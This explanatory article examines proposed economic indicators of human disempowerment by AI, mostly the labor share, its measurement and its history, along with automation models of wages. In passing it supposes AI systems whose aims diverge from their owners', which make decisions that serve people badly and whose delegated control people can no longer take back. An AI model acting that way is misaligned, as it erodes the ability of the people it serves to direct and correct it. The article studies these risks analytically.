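# Economic indicators of human influence in an economy automated by AI

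## Human influence over the economy and what a measure of it must show

Economic indicators of human influence are statistics that track how much people, rather than artificial intelligence (AI) systems, determine what an economy produces and who benefits. The idea comes from research on the risks of AI. Some researchers fear that companies will gradually hand first work and then decisions to AI, until people have lost much of their ability to command resources or affect what the economy does. They call this loss disempowerment. They want to measure it because it could happen without an AI uprising, and there may be no single day on which control changes hands.

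The candidate measures include the share of national income that goes to workers, AI's share of national output, the money that AI systems spend without a person's approval, the number of companies that AI runs, and the concentration of ownership. Government statisticians have published some of these figures for decades, while others exist only as proposals. Nearly all of them are weak measures of human influence because they could also change under ordinary productivity growth, in which output per hour rises while people still decide what to produce and can take back what they delegate. For example, a farmer who buys a tractor shifts income from farmhands to the machine's owner, but people still decide what the farm produces.

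### Why firms serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the worry its name and its fullest statement. Its economic argument starts from the familiar fact that most of what firms produce is more or less what people want. Firms do this because they need people as both workers and customers. They have to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and the money that customers spend comes largely from those wages.

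If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, each firm has a reason to replace its staff, and firms that hold back lose business to rivals that do not. As total wages shrink, so does the spending they fund, and a larger share of demand comes from other sources, such as companies buying computing power and electricity from one another. Eventually, a firm could prosper without employing people or selling to them. Ordinary market forces would then no longer direct production toward what people want, even if no AI had seized power or wanted to.

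*ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written later by one of the coauthors, puts the central point more bluntly: "Companies and governments don't intrinsically care about you." They pursue profit, growth or national security, and for now the best ways to get them involve people. The conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that the damage would spread from the economy to politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that gain from automation can use their money to shape laws that might otherwise slow it.

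The argument depends heavily on the premise that AI will leave little work for people. If people keep a large range of work that AI cannot do, or that buyers want a person to do, firms will still need them, and they will keep the influence that comes from being needed.

In this account, people influence the economy through four channels, and an indicator that tracks one can miss the others entirely. The most obvious channel is work, which gives people influence partly through pay and partly through the power to refuse to work. A strike hurts an employer only if it stops output. Workers could therefore keep their pay but lose that power if a company kept them on out of loyalty or legal duty while AI did the real work. The company's payroll would still look healthy, even though a strike would no longer stop output.

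Buying gives people influence in proportion to their money. A boycott is an organized use of that influence, and it fails when the boycotters' money no longer matters much to the seller. The influence can also weaken when a person still has the money but an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or paying, toward a given goal) chooses what to buy.

Shareholders collect dividends whether or not they work, and whether people or machines staff the company. Ownership is therefore the channel most likely to survive automation, though only for people who own assets. Managers, boards, lenders and officials have influence through the decisions they make, and people can lose this channel while the other three look intact. For example, an investor who leaves every choice to an AI system keeps the income and the legal title, but someone would have to check whether the choices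 still reflect what the investor wants.

### Where the income goes

National accounting puts some limits on what can happen. Economists can count an economy's output in several ways that should agree, because whatever firms produce for final use has a buyer (unsold stock counts as a purchase by the firm that holds it), and the buyer's money becomes somebody's income. In simplified form:

Y = W + K = C + I + G + NX

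Y is output, W is pay for work and K is everything that goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and other assets. On the spending side, C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases and NX is exports minus imports. The income and spending counts differ slightly because the data are imperfect, as the website AI Analytics notes, and statisticians record the gap as a "statistical discrepancy".

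In this simplified form, the labor share (W/Y) and the capital share (K/Y) add up to one, so when the labor share falls, the difference goes to owners. Under present rules, an AI system is never the owner. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) follows an international definition under which production needs an "institutional unit" that takes responsibility for the process and owns the result or has a right to payment for it. A company qualifies but the software it runs does not, so the software's output counts as the company's.

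Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the main critique of the economic argument that automation would disempower everybody, including the owners of capital. Davidson accepts that human wages may vanish, and he expects economic power to become far more concentrated. But he argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income becomes capital income, and capital belongs to people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of computing, since more computing can be built quickly. If it didn't, governments could tax AI income at more than half and give the proceeds to people.

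This seems right about who receives income, and the disappearance of wages alone does not prove as much as the argument's proponents claim. It is less comforting to people who live on wages, because a person with no capital and no saleable work has lost the ability to command resources whether the income goes to machines or shareholders. Davidson also names two ways even owners might lose out. The law could let AI systems hold property, or AI systems whose aims do not quite match their owners' could make more of the decisions about production and consumption on people's behalf and serve them badly. The second would be harder to measure because ownership records would not change.

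Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose a hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. Years later it produces 1,000 units at the same prices, with 90 going to workers and 910 to owners. Workers can buy 50% more than before, but their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 9%. If they own little of the capital, this is relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking part of the economy. Now suppose the growing firms bid up the prices of land and energy until necessities cost three times as much. If workers spend all their wages on necessities, their 90 units buy what 30 used to, which is half their original standard of living. This is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain necessities even though the economy is large.

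The absolute kind would show up in familiar statistics on rents, food and real incomes, and people would notice it when they paid their rent. The relative kind is harder to notice because living standards can rise throughout. It also depends on facts that the example left open, such as who owned the capital. If the workers had held most of the 910 units' worth of capital through their pensions, they would have lost much less, even though the labor share would have fallen just as far.

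### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest five economic indicators to watch. The table lists each one with the channel of influence it relates to and a harmless explanation for the same reading.

| Proposed metric | Channel | How ordinary growth could give the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share of GDP, falling | Working | Pay rises, but profits rise faster, and workers' pension funds hold the shares |
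| AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labor and capital, rising | None directly | AI does more of the work that people ask for |
| Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, rising | Deciding | Boards delegate choices, check the results and can reverse them |
| Unsupervised AI spending, rising | Buying and deciding | Agents reorder supplies within a budget that a person set |
| Wealth in AI-heavy industries against human-centered ones, shifting to the former | Owning, loosely | Ordinary savers hold shares in the AI-heavy firms |

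Only the labor share has a long official record. It stood at 52.8% in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, though Fortune (2026) cites an economist who traces the underlying productivity gains largely to the years before the AI boom. *Measuring the AI Economy* provides a first framework for measuring AI's share of output in the United States. Measures of human decision-making are even less developed. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

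Even with better data, it would be unclear how to tell AI that helpfully extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence, a question Kulveit and colleagues leave open. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the measures proposed so far track how much people use AI, which can empower them as easily as it disempowers them. If every programmer had AI write all their code, measured use would be at its maximum whether the programmers had lost control of their software or were building things they could never have built alone.

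Handing decisions to AI is sometimes sensible. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) cites research going back to Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that statistical prediction can beat human judgment in some domains. Collins still worries about where competition to delegate might lead. Davidson argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since such systems might get people more of what they want. On that view, a high fraction of decisions made by AI could be a sign of human influence, but the fraction alone can't show this because it doesn't measure alignment or oversight.

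There is some direct evidence that people can use AI without being disempowered by it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for disempowerment, meaning that the exchange could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. This low rate does not show that human influence over the economy is secure, because the study looked at individuals in single conversations and treats structural disempowerment as separate and more permanent. The paper does describe one way the two could be connected, in which teams of people and AI whose output has drifted from human values still outcompete people working alone. The study also shows that researchers can measure the harm without using the amount of AI use as a proxy for it.

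The LessWrong post suggests some possible measures to use instead. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a given trade, or ask whether people can still predict what a system will do. They could also borrow formal definitions of empowerment, which roughly count how many different outcomes an agent can bring about. The post warns that the owner of a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons would score very well on such a measure without being especially powerful. It also suggests checking whether human approval of AI decisions is real or a rubber stamp.

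### When a reading counts as evidence

Intelligence analysts ran into the same difficulty decades ago. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described research at the CIA on how to weigh signs of a coming war. He called evidence diagnostic when its chance of appearing differs between one hypothesis and the other. Troops moving to a border are diagnostic if they are, say, twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not. The rule for updating is

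R = P × L

where P is the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence, R is the odds after it, and L, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the alternative is true. When L equals one the evidence changes nothing, however dramatic it looks.

The two hypotheses about the economy are disempowerment and ordinary productivity growth. An indicator reading supports disempowerment only if it is more likely under disempowerment than under ordinary growth, and the support is stronger the more likely it is under disempowerment relative to ordinary growth.

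Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that disempowerment is under way. An indicator then gives a reading that would appear in 90% of the histories in which people lose influence, and in 60% of those in which the economy merely becomes more productive. This reading is only weak evidence of disempowerment, because it is also common without it. The initial odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio L is 90/60, or 1.5, so the new odds are 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, which is a probability of about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 possible histories, 100 involve disempowerment and 90 of those show the reading, while 900 are ordinary and 540 of those show it too. So 90 of the 630 histories with the reading involve disempowerment.

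This sort of indicator is a poor alarm, but it is more useful for reassurance. If the reading does not appear, L is 10/40, and the estimated probability of disempowerment drops from 10% to under 3%. This applies only if disempowerment would have had time to affect the indicator.

Adding indicators strengthens the evidence less than their number suggests, because the proposed metrics are not independent. Six readings, each with an L of 1.5, would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 56% if they were independent. But if firms replace staff with AI, that one change may lower the labor share, raise AI's share of output and shift wealth toward AI-heavy industries. An observer who multiplies by 1.5 for each of these effects is counting one event three times.

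Zlotnick found a subtler problem with hypotheses that combine different situations. "No invasion" might mean that all is calm, or that a big country is bullying a small one without meaning to invade. Once threats and military alerts have ruled out calm, troop movements are almost as likely under bullying as under invasion, so L falls to about one when the analyst most wants help. "Ordinary growth" also combines different situations. The 60% above might be an average of 90% in histories where AI automates heavily under human direction and 30% in histories where automation stays modest, with equal numbers of each. Once heavy automation is obvious, the modest histories are ruled out. The probability is then 90% under both hypotheses, so the indicator no longer helps to distinguish them.

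A discriminating indicator must read differently under disempowerment than under ordinary productivity growth in the remaining cases, where AI does most of the work either way. People's ability to take back what they have delegated is a natural candidate, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. Suppose a large company tries to return a set of decisions to its managers and cannot. If such a trial would fail in half of disempowerment histories and in 5% of ordinary ones (again invented figures), L is 10, and a single failure would raise a 10% suspicion of disempowerment to about 53%.

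## The labor share: how it is measured and why it fell before AI

The labor share has a long official record, so an observer can count its past false alarms instead of making up figures for them. In the United States, the share has fallen for about 25 years, and most of the fall came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The apparent size of the fall also depends on accounting choices unrelated to AI.

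### What the official figure counts

The US figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release. It covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025. The bureau leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, including the rent that national accountants assume homeowners pay themselves. For the remaining businesses the calculation is:

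Labor share = (pay of employees + estimated pay of the self-employed) / value of output

Employees' pay includes wages, benefits and the employer's contributions to those benefits. The bureau has to estimate the pay of the self-employed because their income combines pay for work with a return on equipment, and nobody records the split. It assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. It therefore treats a surgeon who owns a practice as earning the sector's average hourly pay and counts the rest of the surgeon's income as capital income.

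According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the labor share was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second. The December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 52.7% for the third quarter, a record low.

Labor share figures are revised after publication, sometimes by more than the change that made the news. The bureau first put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, as Indeed Hiring Lab reported. Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* gave a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. A few months later 54.1% was also a record low, so the bureau must have raised the earlier figure in the meantime. The latest record is 0.1 points below the previous one. In the same December release, the bureau cut its estimate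 of second-quarter pay growth by one percentage point at an annual rate, which alone would lower the second-quarter share by about 0.1 points.

No common measure of the labor share has been stable since 2000. The literature on disempowerment cites a share that was stable at around 60%, which fairly describes the late twentieth century, when the share hovered around 63% according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve gave a postwar range of 60% to 65% and dated the start of the decline to 2001. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the official series has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. A level near 60% can still be right for some measures of the whole economy.

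Other whole-economy measures give a lower labor share than the official 52.7%. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income. The ratio is lower partly because its denominator includes housing, which pays almost nothing to labor, and partly because it counts no pay for the self-employed.

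The labor share has also fallen outside the United States. It fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including Germany, Japan, China and India, according to data cited by the Conversable Economist blog. The exceptions were Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom.

### Choices that move the number

The data on the 16 economies come from Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, whose review of the ways to measure the share appeared in a journal in 2024. The working-paper version, *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023), uses an Uber driver to explain why self-employed income is hard to divide between labor and capital. The driver's earnings include pay for the hours at the wheel and a return on the car, which could have been leased to another driver, but the tax authorities see only the total, net of expenses.

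His figures for the United States in 2019 show how much the choice matters. GDP was $21,521 billion. Taxes on production, less subsidies, were $1,480 billion, which left $20,041 billion to divide between labor and capital. Employees received $11,448 billion of this and the self-employed $1,554 billion.

| Treatment of self-employed income | Calculation ($ billion) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is capital income | 11,448 / 20,041 | 57.1% |
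| It splits as income does in the rest of the economy | 11,448 / (20,041 − 1,554) | 61.9% |
| All of it is pay for work | (11,448 + 1,554) / 20,041 | 64.9% |

The share moves by almost eight points although nobody's income has changed. Karabarbounis prefers the middle row, since he sees no reason why an unincorporated business should use labor differently from an incorporated one. He considers the top row the least satisfactory. The official method is a fourth option, and of the methods he compares, the one closest to it gives the steepest decline in recent decades. On his preferred whole-economy measure, the share fell by about seven points between the end of the Second World War and 2022, whereas the official series has fallen by about 11 points since 2000.

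Depreciation makes an even larger difference. Machines wear out and software goes out of date, at a cost of $3,480 billion in 2019. Subtracting that cost from the income to be divided raises the middle row from 61.9% to about 76%. Economists who study distribution often prefer this net measure, because households cannot consume the money that replaces worn-out machines. Karabarbounis prefers the gross measure, because depreciation absorbs resources and statisticians have to estimate it. He notes, however, that firms have shifted toward software and computers, which lose value quickly, and that this lowers the gross share mechanically. Heavy spending on AI hardware would do the same, and some of the resulting fall would reflect the cost of replacing computers rather than a gain to their owners.

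The measured labor share also depends on how the accounts treat intangible assets such as software, research and brands. Suppose a firm produces output worth 100, pays its workers 60, and spends 10 on building a brand, which the accounts treat as an ordinary expense. If statisticians reclassify that spending as investment, output rises to 110, the extra 10 counts as capital income, and the labor share falls from 60% to 54.5%.

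Stock-based pay can make the labor share look too low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts the most common kind of stock option as compensation when an employee exercises it, so the pay can enter the accounts years after the work. When a US company books domestic profits in a low-tax country, the labor share looks too high because recorded domestic income is too small.

The tax code has also encouraged some business owners to relabel their pay as profit. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on businesses that changed their legal form so that their profits would face personal instead of corporate income tax. Owners who worked in these firms, many of them professionals in health care, finance and consulting, could then take as profit what they had once taken as salary. Zidar and Zwick attribute about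 a third of the fall in the corporate labor share to this change. If the same fraction applied to the official series, which covers more than corporations, about seven of the 11 points of decline would remain.

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that alarm over labor's falling share of income is also misplaced because companies kept most of the growth in profits for reinvestment. Between early 2015 and early 2026, net dividends and interest payments grew 52%, while the income of households and government grew 72%.

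An example from Karabarbounis shows why this may not be much comfort to workers. Out of 100 in output, workers receive 60, shareholders receive 20 in dividends, and companies spend the other 20 on new equipment. Labor's share is 60% of output but 75% of what people consume this year. He rejects the higher figure as a guide to who is better off, because the new equipment belongs to the shareholders and will earn them income later. This seems right, and it matters especially for measuring influence, since reinvested profits give owners a larger claim on future production.

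### Why the share fell after 2000

A substantial decline remains after the relabeling is set aside, and there is no strong consensus about its deeper causes. Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause, both directly and through its effects on market structure, but acknowledges that this is not necessarily the dominant view.

One version of the technological explanation is that capital goods have become cheaper. Whether this lowers the labor share depends on how readily firms swap labor for capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labor when its relative cost falls by 1%. In the standard model:

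K/W is proportional to (r/w)^(1 − σ)

K and W are capital and labor income, r is the cost of using a unit of capital, and w is the wage. Suppose labor initially gets 64% of income, and the cost of capital relative to wages then halves. If σ is 1, firms use twice as much capital relative to labor, so the shares stay the same. If σ is 1.25, K/W rises by a factor of 1.19 and the labor share falls to about 60%. If σ is 0.8, the labor share rises to about 67%, because firms don't buy enough extra capital to make up for its lower cost. Cheaper computers therefore explain the decline only if σ is above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is.

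Automation can lower the labor share even when that condition does not hold. In the model that the Conversable Economist summarizes, production consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. Industrial robots and accounting software move tasks out of that group, and the income from those tasks goes to capital. This explanation fits the breadth of the decline, which has reached almost all US industries and most large economies. But some researchers use the falling labor share as their measure of automation, so their results are not independent evidence that automation caused the fall.

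The evidence for market power is also fairly good. A growing part of economic activity takes place in large firms, which spend a smaller fraction of their income on labor and may be able to charge prices further above their costs. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations is high by historical standards and rose after the pandemic. Weaker competition would explain high returns better than cheap capital alone, because firms that can easily add capital should keep adding it until returns come down. Technology may still be behind some of the market power, since a digital product costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to supply to one more customer, which favors large sellers.

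Globalization is less convincing as a complete explanation, because the labor share also fell in China, India, Mexico and Thailand. If rich countries had simply moved labor-intensive production to poorer ones, the labor share should have fallen in the rich countries and risen in the poorer ones. Trade may have contributed to the American decline, but something else must have caused the declines in those four countries.

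The breadth of the fall also counts against workers' weaker bargaining power as the main cause, because the decline of American unions cannot explain what happened in Italy or India. The case is stronger within the United States. Barr lists weak bargaining power as one of three explanations, along with industries dominated by fewer companies and technology that reduces the demand for workers. Bernstein adds that before 2000 the share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could push for higher pay, but lately it has fallen despite low unemployment. Liberty Street Economics, however, reports that since the pandemic the share has responded to the business cycle much as it did in earlier periods.

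### AI and the record low of 2026

Economists and journalists disagreed in 2026 about whether AI had contributed to the latest fall in the labor share. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the fall at least partly to companies' growing use of AI. Phillips mentions researchers who think AI is already holding down pay.

In an interview with Roytburg (2026) for *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains to a decade of conventional automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic. He says the gains largely predate the AI boom and that, in his view, AI has so far mainly concentrated them in fewer firms. This does not reassure him about the future, because he sees no level, 50% or otherwise, below which the labor share cannot fall. In the 1990s, the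 benefits of cheaper software spread from a few leading companies to the rest of the economy, and wages then rose, but Roytburg cautions that the benefits of AI may not spread on the same timetable.

The official data support Daco's doubts about AI. Bernstein gives a simple rule for changes in the labor share:

Percentage change in labor share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in productivity

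In the second quarter of 2026, according to the September figures for all businesses including farms, hourly pay grew at an annual rate of 2.4%, the prices of what businesses produce at 7.4%, and productivity at 1.2%. The rule therefore gives a fall in the labor share of about 6% at an annual rate, or 1.5% within the quarter. That would lower the share from 53.7% in the first quarter to about 52.9%, very close to the official figure. Productivity accounts for little of the fall. If prices had not changed and pay had grown as it did, the labor share would have risen. The main cause was a burst of inflation, which Roytburg attributes to oil and Bernstein to war.

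Productivity then grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while the published labor share fell by only 0.1 points. Two quarters of data are too few to show how AI is affecting pay, but they fit poorly with the idea that AI suddenly made workers more productive and employers kept the gains.

Barr described the decline over the past year as particularly steep, but later figures show a smaller fall. In September, the figures for all businesses implied a fall of about 3% in the year to the second quarter. By early November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series showed a fall of 1.8%. Farms are too small a part of the economy to explain much of the difference, so most of it probably comes from revisions to the data.

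Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, goes further, arguing in an article for the data company Haver Analytics that labor's share has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared, once customs duties are treated correctly. Duties add to the value of output, but the money goes to the government and not to workers or owners. If new duties added 1% to the value of output, a labor share of 54% would drop to about 53.5% with no change in pay or profits. US customs duties have risen sharply in recent times, and private nonfarm businesses pay almost all of them, so the official labor share reflects nearly the full effect. Prakken allows that AI may already be affecting vulnerable industries in ways that economy-wide figures don't show, or that its effects may take longer to arrive.

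Even if he is wrong, AI can have caused only a small part of the decline since 2000. The share had already dropped to about 57% by the early 2010s, before generative AI was in use, and that drop accounts for around seven of the 11 points.

### How often it would have raised a false alarm

An indicator's specificity is how often it gives no alarm when there is nothing to detect. We can estimate it for the labor share by assuming that AI was not displacing human influence across the economy before the end of 2022, and counting any reading from that period below 60%, the bottom of Barr's postwar range, as a false alarm.

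The 23 years from 2000 to 2022 then contain at least 13 years of false alarm, from 2010 onward, so the specificity is at most 10/23, or about 43%. Even if disempowerment always pushed the share below 60%, the likelihood ratio would be no higher than 23/13, or about 1.8, and a reading below 60% would raise the probability of disempowerment from 10% to only about 16%. This probably overstates the indicator's value, because the 13 years belong to one long decline and are not separate tests. It might be more accurate to count them as a single false alarm that has continued since 2010, which leaves the 60% threshold unable to signal anything new.

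Record lows in the labor share are not a very useful signal, because a series with a downward trend sets them regularly. The bureau announced at least four between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and later revisions erased one of them.

An alarm based on how fast the share falls could at least switch off again. From 2000 to 2010 the share fell by about 0.7 points a year, with a particularly sharp drop during the financial crisis. In the November data, it fell 1.6%, or roughly 0.9 points, over the year to the third quarter of 2026. A threshold low enough to catch the present decline would very likely have set off the alarm during the financial crisis too. Before 2000 the alarm would have had a different weakness. The Conversable Economist describes falls in the 1960s, 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, each followed by at least a partial recovery, which encouraged people to wait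 for the next rebound. When the share fell again in the early 2000s, it did not rebound.

Better accounting would shrink the measured fall in the labor share but not eliminate it. Karabarbounis finds a decline since 2000 on every measure he compares, including those that avoid the problem of self-employed income, and Barr says that a downward trend remains after the adjustments. Workers may really have lost some bargaining power, but the fall was a false alarm about human influence, because the income they lost went to other people, who owned the firms and still decided what to do with them.

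## What a falling labor share says about wages and influence

A much larger fall in the labor share caused by AI might be a real warning, unlike the decline since 2000. Economists have modeled automation continuing until machines can do every job. In some of these models, wages collapse along with the labor share. In others, wages keep rising while the share falls toward zero, and in one the share instead climbs toward 100%.

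### From tasks to a formula

Economists usually describe automation with a task model, in which producing anything takes many separate tasks. A restaurant meal, for example, involves ordering the ingredients, cooking them, carrying the plates and taking the money. People can do all of these tasks and machines can do some, and firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. When machines take over another task, the people who did it move into the remaining tasks, and the extra competition there pushes wages down. But production also becomes cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do and pushes wages up, so the average wage can rise or fall.

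A more compact model leaves out the individual tasks and treats the economy as one big recipe for combining capital and labor. Its main ingredient is again σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two:

Y = A[αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A is overall productivity and α is the weight on capital. K and L are now the amounts of capital and labor, not the income they earn. If markets are competitive, each unit of labor earns what it adds to output, and:

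Labor share = (1 − α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

Suppose σ is 2, so ρ is 0.5. Let α be 0.4, and fix A and L at 1. With one unit of capital, the labor share is 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6), or 60%. With 100 units, K^ρ is 10, so the labor share is 0.6/(4 + 0.6), or about 13%. Output grows from 1 to 21.2. The wage is labor's share of output, so it rises by a factor of 4.6, from 0.6 to 2.76.

Now suppose σ is 0.5 and everything else is the same. The labor share rises from 60% to 99% as capital grows, but output increases only 1.7-fold and the wage only 2.7-fold. Workers end up better paid in the economy where their share collapsed, so we can't use the labor share alone to determine which of two economies pays its workers more.

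In this formula, more capital always raises wages, partly because α stays fixed. A fixed α means that adding machines doesn't widen the range of tasks they can do. Economic models of AI have to allow for machines taking over more and more tasks.

### When machines can do almost everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity and none above it, and that level rises as computing improves.

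Wages stay high as long as labor is scarce compared with capital. Labor stops being scarce when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labor. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, that threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond it, the tasks that only people can do are too few to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines also do, and competition lowers everybody's wage to what a machine earns for the same work.

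The fall can be abrupt. In one example with this much capital, where tasks are poor substitutes, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. Under the model's equations, the labor share is 91% when machines can do 80% of tasks and 9% when they can do 91%, so a high labor share would have given no warning shortly before the collapse. The example is extreme because it holds capital fixed, whereas real firms would respond to automation by investing more.

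Korinek and Suh let capital grow in their four main simulations, which differ in how complex human work can get. If the complexity of tasks has a limit, perhaps because the human brain's computing capacity is limited, machines eventually do everything. Otherwise, some work always remains for people. This second case can also represent a society that chooses not to automate some jobs, such as those of judges and priests.

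| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year | Slips a little |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation | Falls toward zero |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Falls toward zero sooner |
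| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all of them | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Drops sharply, then stabilizes |

An unlimited supply of human tasks is not enough to protect the labor share, because the speed of automation also matters. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, wages eventually stagnate if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and the labor share falls to zero. If they take over less than 9% a year, wages grow as fast as output and the share settles at a constant level. Between those speeds, wages grow forever but more slowly than output. At 12%, for example, wages would grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, and the labor share would halve about every 12 years. (Korinek and Suh state that the share approaches one in this middle range, but the growth rates they give imply that it approaches zero.)

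The choice of scenario matters for the debate about disempowerment. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the baseline AGI scenario, in which machines take over every task. Nottingham first preferred the scenario with unlimited tasks, but came to doubt it after the economist Philip Trammell objected that high wages give firms a reason to automate whatever people still do. Korinek and Suh assume that automation advances at a set pace regardless of wages. If high wages speed it up, the labor share could fall even with unlimited tasks.

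In one of their extensions, production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even when some tasks always remain for people. In another, wages can start growing again after a collapse if AI speeds up innovation enough.

### When a lower share comes with higher pay

The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the labor share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) use this identity to study which labor share gives the highest wage. Workers get little of what the economy produces if the share is very low, but a very high share may mean that the economy uses too little automation and produces too little. Under certain conditions, the wage is highest at a single labor share between these extremes, and they prove that this share depends only on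 the amount of capital per unit of labor.

They then estimate where twelve industrialized countries stand, using data from 1954 to 2019 for the United States and from 1995 onward for Japan and ten European countries. In all twelve, they find that the labor share is above the level that maximizes wages, so more automation would raise average pay. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages over the period to the falling share.

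These estimates are much less convincing than the theorem, because their sign depends on the units in which capital is measured. In the simplest version of the formula, with σ equal to 1, a 1% rise in the labor share changes the wage by this percentage:

1 − λ ln(k)

Here λ is the labor share and k is capital per hour worked. Suppose λ is 0.6 and capital per hour worked is $200. If k is measured in dollars, the result is 1 − 0.6 × 5.3, or about −2.2, so a lower share raises wages. If k is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the result is 1 − 0.6 × (−1.6), or about +2.0, so a lower share reduces wages. Because the sign depends on the unit chosen for the same amount of capital, the formula cannot be used to determine whether more automation would raise pay in any of the twelve countries.

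Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They acknowledge that if the labor share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should fall too. Market power may have caused part of the decline in the American labor share.

An explicit model of how AI would change production gives better support for the general idea. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares an economy without AI to three possible paths to 2030, but assigns the paths no probabilities. In the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office work).

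| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

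The more the labor share falls, the more the average wage rises. But in the extreme case, the average wage is a poor guide to how workers are doing. Office workers lose a lot while electricians and builders gain. Capital income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, but total pay is only 0.5% higher because so many people are out of work.

Even the rise in the average wage depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in the price of renting it. If the economy added data centers and machines much more slowly, capital would become expensive, its owners would take more of the gains, and the average wage could fall below what it would have been without AI.

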